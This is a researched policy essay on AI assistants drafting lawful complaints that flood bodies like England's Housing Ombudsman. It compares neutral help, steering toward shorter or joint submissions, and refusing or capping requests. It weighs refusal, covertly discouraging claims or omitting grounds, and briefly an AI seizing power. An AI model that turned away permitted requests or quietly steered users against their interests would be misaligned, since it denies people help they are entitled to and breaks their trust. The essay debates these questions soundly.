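# How AI assistants should handle lawful requests that overload institutions in bulk

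## What the problem is and what an assistant can do about it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can write a complaint, an appeal, an objection or a freedom-of-information request in under a minute. Public bodies have to read these letters, and the law often requires them to reply. Each letter may be lawful, and its sender may well deserve what it asks for, but enough of them can slow an office down for everyone who needs it. The people who design assistants have to decide how an assistant should respond when a user asks for help with such a letter.

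### A tenant's complaint

A tenant of an English housing association might ask an assistant to write her complaint to the Housing Ombudsman, which makes the final decision in disputes between social landlords and their residents. Her bedroom has had mould for two winters, and she has gone through both stages of her landlord's complaints procedure. The Ombudsman's service is free, and the membership rules in the Housing Ombudsman's *Telling residents about our service* require her landlord to tell her about it. She may well be right. *Housing Ombudsman's Annual Complaints Review finds landlords resolving more issues* (Preddy, 2026) reports that the Ombudsman upheld 62% of complaints in 2025-26, and over 75% of those about damp and mould.

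The queue she would join is already long. The Housing Ombudsman accepted 2,253 cases for investigation in 2020-21, and its *Business Plan 2026-27* (2026) forecasts over 13,000 for 2025-26 and a further 60% rise the following year. The Ombudsman forecast that, without action, more than 21,000 cases would be open by the end of 2027-28. Each case costs about £2,220. Landlords pay for the service through a fee on every home they own, but the Housing Ombudsman's *Business Plan 2026-27 consultation feedback report* (2026) acknowledges that the money ultimately comes from residents' rent.

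How much of this growth comes from AI is unclear. The Ombudsman bases its forecast on past increases, higher standards for landlords and more complaints reaching the second stage of landlords' procedures, and does not list AI as a reason. In *Will complaint-handling be one of the first social landlord services*, an article from his time as Ombudsman, Richard Blakeway mentioned a sharp August increase in referrals and said he was hearing that residents may be using AI to escalate complaints. This suggests a link but doesn't establish one. Some delay is unrelated to complaints. In October 2026, for example, the Housing Ombudsman announced that a security incident at an outside supplier had affected its case management system.

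The tenant's request is hard to handle because she has every right to make it, but the burden falls on other people. In April 2026 the Ombudsman was completing a little over 800 investigations a month, or roughly one every 55 minutes, day and night. If staff took cases strictly in order and their number stayed fixed, her complaint would delay everyone behind her by less than an hour. A thousand more complaints from other tenants would delay them by about five weeks. This is only a rough guide, because in practice high-risk cases go faster and the Ombudsman is hiring. The people who wait include tenants with worse mould than hers, and the caseworkers have more cases to work through. None of the thousand tenants has done anything wrong, and an assistant helping one of them cannot see the other 999.

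### Aggregate burden and flooding

Aggregate burden is the total work and delay that many requests cause together, even though each causes little alone. It falls on a channel, the route by which an institution takes requests, such as a complaints form, a tribunal, or an inbox for information requests. The claimant is the person on whose behalf someone makes the request, here the tenant herself.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI agents bring a government service many more requests, or much more complicated ones, and so put it under substantial strain. "Agents" here include ordinary consumer chatbots, because these usually come with tools such as web search, and "government services" range from welfare offices to courts and public consultations. If an office absorbs a wave of AI-written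 letters without trouble, that is not flooding. Nor is a backlog caused by a real rise in leaking roofs, although the total burden may be just as heavy. The Housing Ombudsman's queue plainly meets the condition about strain, but nobody has established whether AI agents caused the surge.

Schmitz and colleagues call a rise in the number of requests quantitative flooding and a rise in the complexity of each request qualitative flooding. If assistants tell ten thousand tenants about an ombudsman they had never heard of, and half of them write in, the flooding is quantitative. It is qualitative if tenants who would have written anyway send fourteen pages with case law instead of three paragraphs. The two often occur together. The 84 suspected cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected include lawsuits in German social courts, where caseloads have jumped and some letters have run to more than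 4,000 pages. The distinction matters in practice because a limit on how many requests a person may file does little about their length.

In housing, complaints about AI are mostly about length and accuracy. In *AI fuelling rise in overblown and inaccurate tenant complaints, agents warn* (Partington, 2026), letting agents say that long, intricate letters, some of them groundless, are replacing the phone calls and short messages they used to settle quickly. Letting agents are not neutral about tenants' complaints, but the Property Ombudsman, a separate body that handles complaints against property agents, has noticed something similar. In The Negotiator's *Consumers won’t have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman*, the Ombudsman's representative Lesley Horton describes submissions that take more time because the relevant evidence is harder to find among inaccurate or repetitive material.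 The law firm Trowers & Hamlins adds that the prose can obscure the tenant's grievance, so length may hurt the tenant as well as others waiting for their complaints to be handled.

### The costs that an assistant lowers

Many people with reason to complain to public bodies have never done so because it was too much trouble. Friction is the time, effort, money or knowledge that making a request requires of the claimant. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) sorts the burdens citizens face when dealing with the state into learning, compliance and psychological costs. It does not treat all of these burdens as bad, since some serve legitimate purposes.

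Learning costs come from finding out that a service exists, whether one qualifies for it and how to use it. They can be high even for a large and valuable programme. Moynihan and colleagues cite surveys in which 43% of people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American benefit for low earners, did not know about it. The tenant may not know that the Ombudsman exists, or that she should normally finish her landlord's procedure first. An assistant can explain these points in plain language and compare her situation with the eligibility rules.

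Compliance costs are the work of following the rules, such as filling in forms, finding documents and meeting deadlines. The assistant's help is easiest to see here. It turns her account into formal English, puts two years of repair appointments in order, and lists the photographs she should attach.

Psychological burdens include stigma, stress and a sense of powerlessness over the process. The tenant may have to explain the mould to a fifth stranger who seems to doubt her. An assistant that keeps the case history can spare her some of the retelling. It can also explain a curt rejection letter without making her feel stupid for asking.

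There is some evidence that people use assistants in this way. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, examined 4.3 million conversations from public datasets and classed 3.9% of them as political, using a broad definition that includes drafting a complaint to an agency. Most of these conversations were practical, such as asking for information or drafting text, and only a small minority of the exchanges contained an opinion. The datasets are not a representative sample of users, and Zu does not claim that the models' advice is reliably correct.

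Making a process easier and less expensive matters most for people who had been shut out of it. Herd and Moynihan (2025) observe in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* that those with the fewest resources and the greatest needs may struggle most to get through the process. Inside Housing reports in *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order* that Linda Foster and Richard Hitchens, who could not afford lawyers, lost at trial against their housing association and then won their appeal in November 2026 with the help of AI legal software.

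The same fall in costs produces the surge. Schmitz and colleagues use a simple economic model in which people file when they expect the benefit to exceed the cost of filing, so lower costs bring in people who previously thought filing was not quite worth it. In an example they give from before chatbots, reports rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services. The model does not determine how many of the newcomers have a good case.

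### Three other problems

Fraud differs from the tenant's request because she is telling the truth about her bedroom. Schmitz and colleagues describe, among other cases, people in Brazil who sought disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates. An assistant has a reason to refuse to forge a certificate no matter how many people ask.

Some requests are harmful even when only one person makes them, such as a request for a letter that threatens a caseworker. A developer can write a rule against such letters without considering the institution's backlog.

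Some overload comes from organised attempts to disable an office. *When AI floods government services* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, gives the example of a malicious actor who sends information requests in bulk to overwhelm an agency. Each request might look innocent, but someone intends the overload, and an assistant can look for that intent. Most cases in Schmitz and colleagues' collection, however, involve ordinary users acting in good faith.

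The boundaries are less clear than this suggests. Claims management companies, which pursue compensation for customers in exchange for a share of it, have long submitted templated claims by the thousand. They want the money, and the overload is a by-product. Courts also know the "vexatious litigant", who files one meritless claim after another, each of them permitted, until the court can hardly cope. Both are closer to the tenant's situation than to sabotage because what they do is lawful, but the volume of their filings is visible in a way that hers is not.

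### Drafting a letter and filing it

In the tenant's case, the assistant writes the text. The tenant ideally reads it, then pastes it into the Ombudsman's form and submits it. Nearly all the flooding that Schmitz and colleagues found happens this way, with a language model writing the text and a person doing the rest. They saw no evidence yet of agents working through government websites on their own. This may be partly because officials are less able to notice agents. A rambling letter full of invented law is easy to recognize as a language model's work, but a short online form looks much the same whoever filled it in.

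An agent that files by itself removes the steps that still take the tenant an evening. TNO, in an article written with Schmitz, expects agents to find their way through procedures, remember the context and follow up without prompting. With access to personal data, they could also search for benefits a person might be owed and apply for all of them. For the tenant, an agent could file one complaint about the mould and another about the service charge, then ask for progress every Monday. An agent can also count the forms it submits, while a chatbot that drafts a letter can't tell whether the user ever sent it.

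### Three responses

A developer can settle much of this in advance by writing the behaviour it wants into a specification and training the model on examples and graded answers that fit it. Because everyone uses the same model, a line in the specification works as a policy for answering every tenant who sends the same kind of message.

Neutral compliance means helping with any lawful request as asked, without weighing the combined burden of many such requests. The assistant might still keep the letter short if that gives the tenant a better chance, but it would not consider the length of the queue. It could reply, "Here is your complaint. I've put the dates in order and marked where to attach your landlord's final response. Would you like the tone firmer?"

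Steering means helping while openly suggesting another form or route that the user is free to decline. The assistant can suggest keeping the request short. *Using AI to help you with your complaint*, Barnet Council's guidance for residents of the London borough, recommends setting out what happened, when it happened and how it affected you, and its sample prompts include instructions to leave out legal references. The assistant can also suggest combining similar requests into one, such as a petition, a group complaint or a test case. It might tell the tenant: "I've kept this to one page, which is quicker for the caseworker and leaves more time for other people's cases. If you'd prefer a longer version with the legal background, I'll write it. Do any of your neighbours have the same damp? If so, we could look at whether you can complain together."

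Refusal means declining to help with a request, and capping means limiting how many requests one person or organisation may make. The strictest reply would be: "The Ombudsman has more complaints than it can deal with at the moment, so I won't draft this one. You can still complain by phone or through the online form." A cap is milder. With a limit of three complaints a year, the tenant would still get her letter about the mould, as she would under neutral compliance. She would be refused only on her fourth request, when the reply would be: "I've already helped you with three complaints to the Ombudsman this year, which is my limit. You can still send this one yourself." A claims company working through a list of several hundred tenants would reach the same limit within hours.

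## The case for helping with every lawful request as asked

Under neutral compliance, the assistant writes the letter for the tenant with the mouldy bedroom and leaves the Ombudsman to manage its own queue. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, describes a range of possible AI systems, from something like a hammer, a pure extension of its owner's will, to a system with goals entirely its own. A neutrally compliant assistant is near the hammer end of this range, although it would still refuse to forge a medical certificate.

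### Who may file

Legislators and the Ombudsman have already decided who may complain, about which landlords, and what residents must do first. Voters can influence these rules and courts can review them. If the rules let in too many complaints, the people responsible can change them. A developer that makes its assistant reluctant to help with complaints also changes whose complaints get through in practice, but residents have no vote on that change and no right to appeal it.

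Some public services also depend on people not claiming what they are entitled to. Schmitz and colleagues give the example of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which bases its benefit budgets on past take-up. They add that some governments tolerate or deliberately maintain burdens that keep applications down. Some of the money saved this way was owed to people who never applied for it. An assistant that discouraged applications to protect such a budget would be enforcing a limit that is not in the eligibility rules.

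This argument has limits. A right to complain does not include a right to have a company's software write the complaint, and legislators may have left a channel free and open because they expected few people to use it. Someone defending neutral compliance can grant both points. An assistant that writes cover letters, poems and complaints to airlines for anyone who asks is already a general service, so its developer needs a reason to withhold it from people who want something from a public body. If legislators were relying on the effort of writing a letter to limit how many people wrote, they should decide what replaces it.

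### What the assistant can know

The assistant has the tenant's account and perhaps some photographs, but it hasn't seen the landlord's repair records or anyone else's complaint. With web search it could find the size of the Ombudsman's backlog, but it couldn't learn from that number whether her bedroom is worse than those in the complaints ahead of hers. The Ombudsman's staff are much better placed to judge this because they hold the files.

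Even the cause of a backlog is hard to establish. Schmitz and colleagues began with 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries and kept fewer than one in twenty, mostly because they required an official or another credible source to attribute the surge to AI. Some of the increases they kept began before ChatGPT's release, and they make no causal claims about AI's part in the rest. An assistant would have to judge the same question during a conversation, with less evidence.

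If an assistant holds back to avoid overloading an institution, the loss falls on whoever asks next, who may have a stronger case than most of the people already waiting. It also falls mainly on people who need help with writing, because those who can easily write their own letters to the Ombudsman will continue to do so.

The argument from ignorance is much weaker when an agent files claims in bulk, so a defender of neutral compliance needs other reasons in that case.

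### Help that better-off claimants already had

People paid for help in dealing with public bodies long before chatbots existed. Schmitz and colleagues compare AI agents to tax accountants, who make sure their clients get the largest refund they are due. Nobody expects an accountant to leave out a deduction because the tax office is short of staff. Claims companies and law firms have offered similar help for years to people who could pay, or whose claims were large enough to take on for a share of the payout.

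"Equality of arms" is the legal principle that each side in a dispute should have a reasonable chance to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage. The tenant's landlord has staff to answer complaints and can call a solicitor about difficult ones. Until recently, she had only a form and her own spare time. Writing in Local Government Lawyer in 2026, lawyers at the firm Sharpe Pritchard acknowledge that having to complain in writing has been a barrier for some people with legitimate grievances. Their firm advises local authorities, which have to answer such complaints, so the admission carries some weight. They also think that well-prepared complaints can help public bodies identify systemic problems.

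Etherington (2026), in *The “Inequality of Arms” Problem*, argues that the regulator is now the one at a disadvantage, because complainants and the professionals they complain about can both produce detailed arguments within minutes, while the regulator still has to investigate fairly and give reasons. This is a fair description of the problem, but her remedy suits neutral compliance fairly well. She argues that regulators need no new legal powers, because they don't have to answer every point in a long submission and can ask for clarification, narrow the issues or set a page limit. If she is right, the regulator can largely control how much of a submission it has to deal with, and the assistant need not do so on its behalf. However, a page limit doesn't reduce the number of submissions, and the regulator still has to consider each one.

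Landlords can use the same assistants as tenants, so the gap between them may close by less than claimed, while the caseworker gets longer letters from both. But a rule that made assistants hold back from helping with complaints would not make the two sides more equal. It would never apply to a housing officer who asks for help replying to a complaint, because his reply doesn't add a case to anyone's queue.

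### Whether the user can trust the advice

Suppose the tenant asks whether she should also complain about her service charge, and the assistant replies that it probably isn't worth it. If the assistant works only for her, she can take this as an opinion about her chances. If its developer has also trained it to spare the Ombudsman, she can't tell whether it gave that answer because the charge is reasonable or because the Ombudsman is busy. Her doubt may well spread to other subjects, because she doesn't know where else the developer has brought in other people's interests. Many people who rely on a free chatbot have no solicitor who could check its answers.

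An assistant does less damage if it is open about weighing other people's interests. If it tells the user that a shorter letter would also save the caseworker time, the user can discount the advice accordingly. But it is easier for an assistant to be open about what it includes than about what it omits. If it never mentions a second ground of complaint, the user won't know to allow for the omission.

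People can trust an adviser who has more than one loyalty. Most patients still trust doctors who hold back antibiotics partly to slow the spread of resistance. But those doctors follow published guidance and answer to a regulator, and their patients can ask another doctor. The argument from trust is strongest when a user has none of these protections.

### The comparison with lawyers

Lawyers have argued for half a century about whether a professional may serve a client without weighing the effects on everyone else. Charles Fried's article *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976) defends doing so. Fried sees a lawyer as a friend for the special purpose of dealing with the legal system. He argues that people don't have to care equally about everyone, and that "we are entitled to reserve a portion of our concern" and give it to whom we like.

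Fried's argument carries over badly to AI. Permission to be partial makes sense for a person with limited time and attention, who would have no life of her own if she had to be impartial about everything. But an assistant used by millions is a "friend" to the tenant, to many of the people behind her in the queue and possibly to the caseworker who summarises their letters, so loyalty can't settle whose interests come first. A more modest part of the argument still applies. People can't make much use of rights they don't understand, so someone who explains the rules and helps them act gives them more control over their lives.

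Richard Wasserstrom criticised the legal profession a year before Fried's article appeared. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 25 Wasserstrom, “Lawyers as Professionals”*, a set of course notes, summarises his argument that some roles allow people to put aside moral considerations that would otherwise count, as when parents favour their own children over needier ones. In such a role the lawyer becomes "an amoral technician" who, in one of the notes' examples, drafts a will disinheriting a client's children for their anti-war activism. Wasserstrom puts the burden of proof on anyone who defends such a role. He accepts the defence for criminal lawyers, because their clients may lose their liberty and the state has vast resources, but he doubts that it covers much else.

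He also sets out the best argument on the other side, which is that if lawyers replaced the legislature's view of what people may do with their own, the result would be "an oligarchy of lawyers". *The Role of Attorney Conscience*, a defence of lawyers as amoral technicians, takes up this worry and adds that unpopular people get equal access to justice only if lawyers can act for them without seeming to endorse them. The worry is greater for AI than for lawyers. The United States has more than a million lawyers, and a client turned away by one can try another. A handful of companies make the assistants that most people use, and a refusal trained into one assistant reaches all its users at once.

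David Luban's *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) rejects two principles, which Wasserman (1990) explains in a review, *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?* Under partisanship, a lawyer does everything the law allows to help her client win, and under nonaccountability, she bears no moral responsibility for doing so. Luban thinks full partisanship is justified only in criminal defence and possibly for poor, oppressed or vulnerable clients against powerful institutions that resemble the state. The tenant might well qualify, since she is one person facing an organisation that may own thousands of homes. But Luban's exception is meant to correct an imbalance between a client and a stronger opponent, and much of the aggregate burden falls on other tenants who are no stronger than she is. The exception therefore supports helping her argue hard against her landlord but doesn't settle what she owes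 to the people waiting behind her.

One of Wasserman's criticisms of Luban applies differently to AI. Luban justifies a lawyer's troubling act by the good that the whole institution does. He applies this to the Lake Pleasant case, where a man charged with murder told his lawyers about two more victims, and the lawyers kept the secret while the families went on hoping. Wasserman replies that a single breach of confidence would probably have had a negligible effect on criminal defence, because the institution depends on the general practice of confidentiality, which one lawyer's silence doesn't sustain.

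A developer, however, does choose a general practice, because it sets one response policy for everyone who sends the same kind of message. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* similarly argues that small effects in single conversations could add up to an enormous one across hundreds of millions. Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of requests to Gemini involve dealing with government. A developer can therefore defend neutral compliance by pointing to the benefits of a practice in which anyone can get help with a lawful request, but it can't then excuse the resulting queues by saying that one letter makes no difference.

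### Duties to the court

Fried's picture of the lawyer as a loyal friend leaves out part of the job. Katz describes the lawyer as an officer of the court, with public as well as private concerns. *Lawyers as Citizens*, an essay on the profession's civic role, gives lawyers some responsibility for the quality of justice that results from their help.

The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most US states base their own, contain specific duties of this kind. Rule 3.1 forbids a lawyer to bring a claim without a non-frivolous basis in law and fact. Rule 3.3 forbids her to knowingly make a false statement to a court, and requires her to disclose binding authority directly against her client if the other side has missed it. The code for solicitors in England and Wales forbids them to waste the court's time. A critic could fairly point out that lawyers, the supposed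 model for neutral compliance, don't practise it.

A defender can answer that these duties govern how a lawyer conducts each case, not how many people she may help. Rule 3.1 doesn't become stricter when the court has a backlog, and under the official commentary a claim isn't frivolous merely because the lawyer expects it to fail. No rule requires her to turn away a client with an arguable case because several hundred other people have one too. The "cab-rank rule" for English barristers goes further, generally requiring them to accept a case in their field if they are available and the fee is proper.

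An assistant could meet the honesty requirements without considering the queue. It would decline to invent repair dates, check that the cases it cites exist, and warn the tenant about the landlord's best argument. The Sharpe Pritchard lawyers point to *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which a party's court papers cited authorities that did not exist. Keeping invented law out of letters would save public bodies a lot of checking and also help the user.

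This answer works for candour but less well for merit. A lawyer must refuse to bring a frivolous claim even if the client insists. Under neutral compliance, an assistant could warn that a complaint is hopeless but would still write it, because sending one is usually lawful. Lawyers also filter claims because they charge for their time and have a limited amount of it. NYU Law's course outline *Professional Responsibility* includes controlling one's workload among a lawyer's duties, whereas an assistant can take on thousands of cases at once. A lawyer who breaks the rules can also lose her licence, a penalty with no obvious equivalent for a chatbot. Anyone who relies on the analogy with lawyers should probably accept a rule against frivolous claims too, which makes the position a little narrower than helping with everything lawful.

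### Whose values the assistant would follow

In Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* (2026), Tom Davidson and MacAskill argue that AI systems should be more than tools. They want these systems to have "proactive prosocial drives", or tendencies to benefit people other than the user, even at a slight cost to the user. They give the example of a city planner who warns that a new estate could flood, although nobody asked. An assistant that tried to shorten the Ombudsman's queue would act in a similar spirit.

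Davidson and MacAskill themselves warn that a company could use such drives to impose its own values or gain influence. They recommend that companies choose only uncontroversial drives and publish them. To find out which drives are uncontroversial, a company could consider how all its users would want its models to behave in every situation, including in other people's conversations.

Owen Cotton-Barratt took this worry further in a reply to *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. He argued that if customers prefer assistants without social aims, a company that adds such aims may be imposing values on those customers and might drive them to other providers. He suggested that consumer preference, legal mandates or taxes could provide the incentive to add them. Davidson answered that he had meant a norm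 for society as a whole to set, and agreed that it could be a bad idea for one company to act alone. Without such a norm, a developer that trained its assistant to protect overloaded offices would be acting alone.

Tony Senanayake doubted that users' collective preference was a safe guide, because majorities can overlook minorities. Housing complaints show how this could happen. Most users of a popular assistant don't live in English social housing and will never need this Ombudsman. If someone asked them whether people should make fewer demands on overstretched offices, they might agree because they would lose nothing. Senanayake suggested a role for governments, which are accountable and can protect minorities explicitly.

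A reader of Forethought's newsletter wrote more bluntly that no social drive is uncontroversial. That seems too strong, since few people would object to an assistant that suggests warning the neighbours about a gas leak. But sparing a complaints office extra work is controversial. A tenant who has waited a year may want fewer new complaints, which doesn't suit a tenant who is about to file one. Landlords, who pay for the service, may have other reasons for wanting fewer. A developer that sells software to housing associations would have a commercial reason to side with the landlords and present this as public spirit.

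Neutral compliance is also a value choice, since it favours people who file over people who wait. Its advantage is that it leaves the company less discretion, because nobody there has to decide which public offices deserve protection from which members of the public.

### Fees and closed channels

Unlimited help could also backfire on the people who need it most. Public bodies may respond to a surge in requests by charging fees, requiring in-person appointments or closing online forms, all of which deter poorer users disproportionately. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had already added friction in 14 of the 84 cases they studied. Japanese authorities, for example, blocked submissions to a public consultation by IP address, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests.

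A defender would reply that an assistant's restraint hurts much the same people as a fee would, and does so immediately. Many of the people who can't afford a fee probably can't manage the letter alone either, so a refusal would shut them out too. A fee is at least visible, so campaigners can oppose it, ask a court to review it or press for exemptions, and in many jurisdictions the law already forbids fees for welfare applications. But a tenant whose assistant has talked her out of complaining may never find out that she lost anything.

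Governments also have other options. In 21 of the cases, they introduced their own AI tools for tasks such as analysing large numbers of consultation comments. After objections to property valuations surged in the Netherlands, a narrow reform stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain types of request.

An office can often introduce a fee quickly, while redesigning a service may take years. Schmitz and colleagues therefore urge governments to prepare before a surge arrives, and they think it plausible that many will resort to friction because nothing else is fast enough. If that happens, neutral compliance could cause some of the poorest claimants to lose access for years, even if the government is to blame.

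## The case for helping while suggesting shorter or joint submissions

Helping everyone as asked can lead to fees and closed forms. Steering users toward shorter or joint submissions is an attempt to reduce the Ombudsman's workload while still helping the tenant make her complaint. Davidson and MacAskill's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* (March 2026) makes the fullest argument for letting an assistant consider people other than its user.

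### Proactive prosocial drives

Davidson and MacAskill want AI systems to have proactive prosocial drives, which are tendencies to help people other than the user. These drives have to lead to some positive act, so refusing a harmful request doesn't count. One of their examples is a financial adviser who mentions to a client that he could leave money to charity in his will, and explains the tax implications. They want an AI to take such opportunities sometimes, rather than pursue its own idea of the good in everything it does, and they expect the benefits to add up as AI systems take on more of society's work.

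A company could use these drives to push its own values, so Davidson and MacAskill want it to keep to uncontroversial ones. For example, an AI should not look for chances to expand or restrict access to abortion, because many people would see either as a harm. They think users as a whole might accept gentle steering "in ways that everyone benefits from", and would particularly want models to encourage positive-sum actions, which leave people better off overall, over negative-sum ones.

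A company can disclose the drives by publishing its specification, or by putting the drives in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) and publishing that. It can also train the model to answer honestly when users ask about its drives, and to mention them unasked where appropriate. Users and regulators could then check whether a drive that looks public-spirited really serves a special interest.

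Davidson and MacAskill also want the drives to have low priority, so that human control and rules against deception and lawbreaking override them. This is meant to address a different worry, that an AI with strong views about how society should turn out might seize power to get its way. It does little to limit company influence, since even a weak drive can have a large effect over millions of conversations. But it matters for complaints, because an assistant with a drive to spare public offices could not mislead users in order to act on it. For similar reasons, they prefer narrow rules of thumb, such as "Keep complaints short and offer a longer version", to broad goals. An assistant with the broad goal of protecting the capacity of public offices might conclude that the best method is to discourage people from complaining.

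Davidson and MacAskill do not discuss complaints, appeals or information requests. Their view should be extended to these with some care, because an assistant can steer a claimant in at least four ways, and some benefit claimants more than others. It can write a shorter, accurate draft. It can point to a quicker informal route, or check whether a public body has already published the information. It can suggest combining submissions, or it can advise the claimant not to file.

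Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative note, includes draft wording for how an assistant might raise points the user didn't ask about. The assistant should not pretend that such a point answers the user's question, and can introduce it with a phrase such as "One thing that I'll flag separately". It should leave the point out if the user would find it preachy. In the note's example, an aide asks which bills a senator should prioritise, and the assistant mentions that a politically unrewarding pandemic bill could matter enormously, then returns to the question. If the user decides on something the assistant disagrees with, the assistant still helps, unless the request is harmful. By this standard, an assistant could mention the Ombudsman's queue to the tenant once and then help with her letter.

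### A shorter draft

Many complaints offices ask for brief submissions. The Queensland Ombudsman's *Using AI tools for complaints* tells people they don't need a long letter or case law, and suggests using AI to shorten a first draft. *Using AI to Write Complaints*, from Ombudsman Western Australia, supplies a prompt that asks for a simple, clear complaint in the user's own voice. *Using AI*, from the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman, also asks for short, clear complaints. Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, reports that Ireland's data protection commissioners want people to "submit something short and to the point".

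Short letters save these offices work, so their advice alone doesn't prove that brevity helps the people who complain. Their handling of long complaints is better evidence. Ombudsman WA may ask for a rewrite if it detects AI in a complaint. Mid Cheshire Hospitals, an NHS trust, warns that overcomplicated text may take longer to review or be sent back for resubmission. North Tyneside Council's *Helpful guidance for writing your complaint* explains that staff may summarise a long or repetitive complaint and investigate only the main points, with an official choosing those points. *Case Study* from ISCAS, an adjudication service for private healthcare, describes an AI-assisted complaint with so many additional points that the two sides never agreed on what it was about. The complaint stalled, and nobody could investigate the patient's original concerns.

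None of this shows that short complaints succeed more often. Barnet Council says it considers all complaints equally on merit, however people write them, but can reply more quickly to simple ones. Energy Ombudsman's *Using AI to help with your energy dispute* (2026) tells customers that using AI doesn't in itself make a dispute stronger, and that clear information at the start can reduce follow-up questions. The tenant would therefore probably get a faster answer, with less risk that someone misses her point.

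A short draft can also leave out something the tenant needs. In *Stonewater Limited (202415013)* (2025), a decision about another landlord, the Housing Ombudsman noted that a landlord can only respond to a repair problem once someone has reported it. A one-page letter without the dates on which the tenant reported her mould would be worse than a three-page letter that includes them. In some appeals, a claimant who leaves out a ground may not be able to add it later. The assistant should cut repetition, legal padding and invented law before it cuts any facts, and some cases will still need several pages.

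With that caution, this is the easiest kind of steering to defend. The tenant has her own reasons to want a short letter, the caseworker has less to read, and people behind the tenant in the queue may wait slightly less. This is close to Davidson and MacAskill's idea of steering that benefits everyone.

### A quicker route, or an answer that is already public

Some disputes don't need a formal complaint. The Housing Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code FAQs* encourages landlords to phone residents, because a conversation can settle things before they reach the complaints process. An assistant can make this harder. In *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, the law firm CMS warns that forceful drafts full of accusations and legal threats tend to make the recipient defensive, which may make the matter harder to resolve informally. CMS is writing for organisations that receive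 complaints, but a tenant who mainly wants a damp bedroom fixed also benefits if the landlord is still willing to talk.

The assistant has to ask how far a tenant has got with the landlord's procedure before it suggests anything. A phone call or a three-line message is probably a good first step for someone who noticed mould last week, but it would be bad advice for the tenant with two winters of mould, because she has already gone through both stages of the procedure.

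The main risk of the informal route is delay, because the deadline for a formal complaint or appeal may be running while the claimant waits for a reply. An assistant that recommends this route should therefore find the deadline and tell her when to stop waiting. A phone call also leaves no record unless she makes one, so the assistant should suggest that she send a short email afterwards, as the Housing Ombudsman suggests landlords do.

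Checking for published information has fewer drawbacks. Under the UK's Freedom of Information Act, a public authority can refuse to supply information that the requester can reasonably get elsewhere, so someone who asks for a published spreadsheet may wait weeks for a link. An assistant with web search might find the spreadsheet in a minute. If the published version is out of date or lacks the detail the user wants, the assistant can help write a narrower request for what is missing.

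The same check can remove questions from a complaint. In the Stonewater case, tenants of one building complained about repairs and also asked how the landlord calculated service charges and whether the security cameras were recording. The landlord answered these questions within about two weeks. More than two and a half years after the tenants first complained, the Ombudsman reviewed those answers and found nothing wrong with them. Tenants can often send questions like these to the landlord separately and limit the complaint to repairs.

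### Joint complaints and test cases

The Housing Ombudsman's *Guidance on group complaints* (2020), written for its own staff, starts from the rule that only individuals can complain, so a residents' association can't complain in its own right. But the 2018 version of the Ombudsman's rules, which the guidance quotes, let the Ombudsman take one person's complaint as a test case if the facts affected others equally. It could also accept one complaint from several residents with the same landlord if they shared the issues and facts.

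One resident becomes the lead complainant. Before a formal decision, the others give their names and addresses and sign a statement that she may act for them. The Ombudsman then discusses the case only with her, and she has to pass on any news to the others. If the group wants to replace her, everyone signs again. The Ombudsman considers the residents' wishes, but it decides for itself whether to treat the matter as a group complaint.

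Residents have good reasons to complain jointly. The guidance mentions some who fear their landlord will penalise them for complaining alone, and others who expect a complaint from many households to carry more weight. Someone who would never have written to the Ombudsman may be willing to sign a neighbour's statement.

People who join a group complaint give up control to the lead complainant, and may give up part of their remedy. The Ombudsman has to specify whether each order covers everyone or only the lead complainant, and she alone may receive compensation for the time and trouble of pursuing the case. The guidance also gives the example of a broken lift, where the landlord's delay is the same for every household but harms a resident with limited mobility far more than someone who lives one floor up. Under the guidance, staff should consider carefully whether such a complaint belongs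 in a group.

In the Stonewater decision, the Ombudsman declined to examine how the landlord had treated damp and mould in individual homes, because these affect each tenant differently. It looked only at the landlord's overall approach and found no maladministration. It assessed the balconies in the same way but did find fault there. Each tenant in the group received £100 for the failings it found, on top of the £75 or £100 that the landlord had already offered, depending on when the tenant had joined.

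The tenants might have fared no better complaining separately, but damp still looks like a poor subject for a joint complaint. If an assistant asked the tenant about her neighbours' damp and proposed a joint complaint, she could end up without a decision about her own bedroom. She might also have to wait for neighbours to finish the landlord's procedure. A communal boiler that fails for the whole block is a much better subject.

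### Petitions and class actions

People who sign a petition instead of writing separately may have less influence, depending on how the office counts petitions. Midlothian Council, in Scotland, lets its officers decide most planning applications under its *Scheme of Delegation for the Determination of Planning Applications*. The officers must tell councillors about an application if ten or more households have made representations against what the officers recommend, and a local councillor can then ask for the planning committee to decide it. A petition counts as one representation, from its organiser's address, so even one with three hundred signatures doesn't reach the threshold by itself.

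Some English councils had similar rules. Stockton Council's *Planning Committee* describes a threshold of more than five individual letters, with a petition or a set of template letters counting as one. But a national scheme for deciding which applications go to committee took effect on 31 October 2026, according to Kensington and Chelsea Council's *Planning committees*. Hastings Council's *Petitioning a Planning Application* says that under this scheme, a petition alone cannot send an application to committee. If the application goes there anyway, the organiser of a petition against the officer's recommendation may get five minutes to speak. The council directly notifies only the organiser and the applicant that the application is going to committee.

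Petitions can also make people miss a deadline. Residents of Hastings normally have 21 days from the first publicity to submit an online petition, and nobody can sign it after that. Someone who spends three weeks collecting names and gets only eight has no valid petition and may be too late to send her own letter. Midlothian Council, however, does in practice consider late comments if they arrive before officers finish their report.

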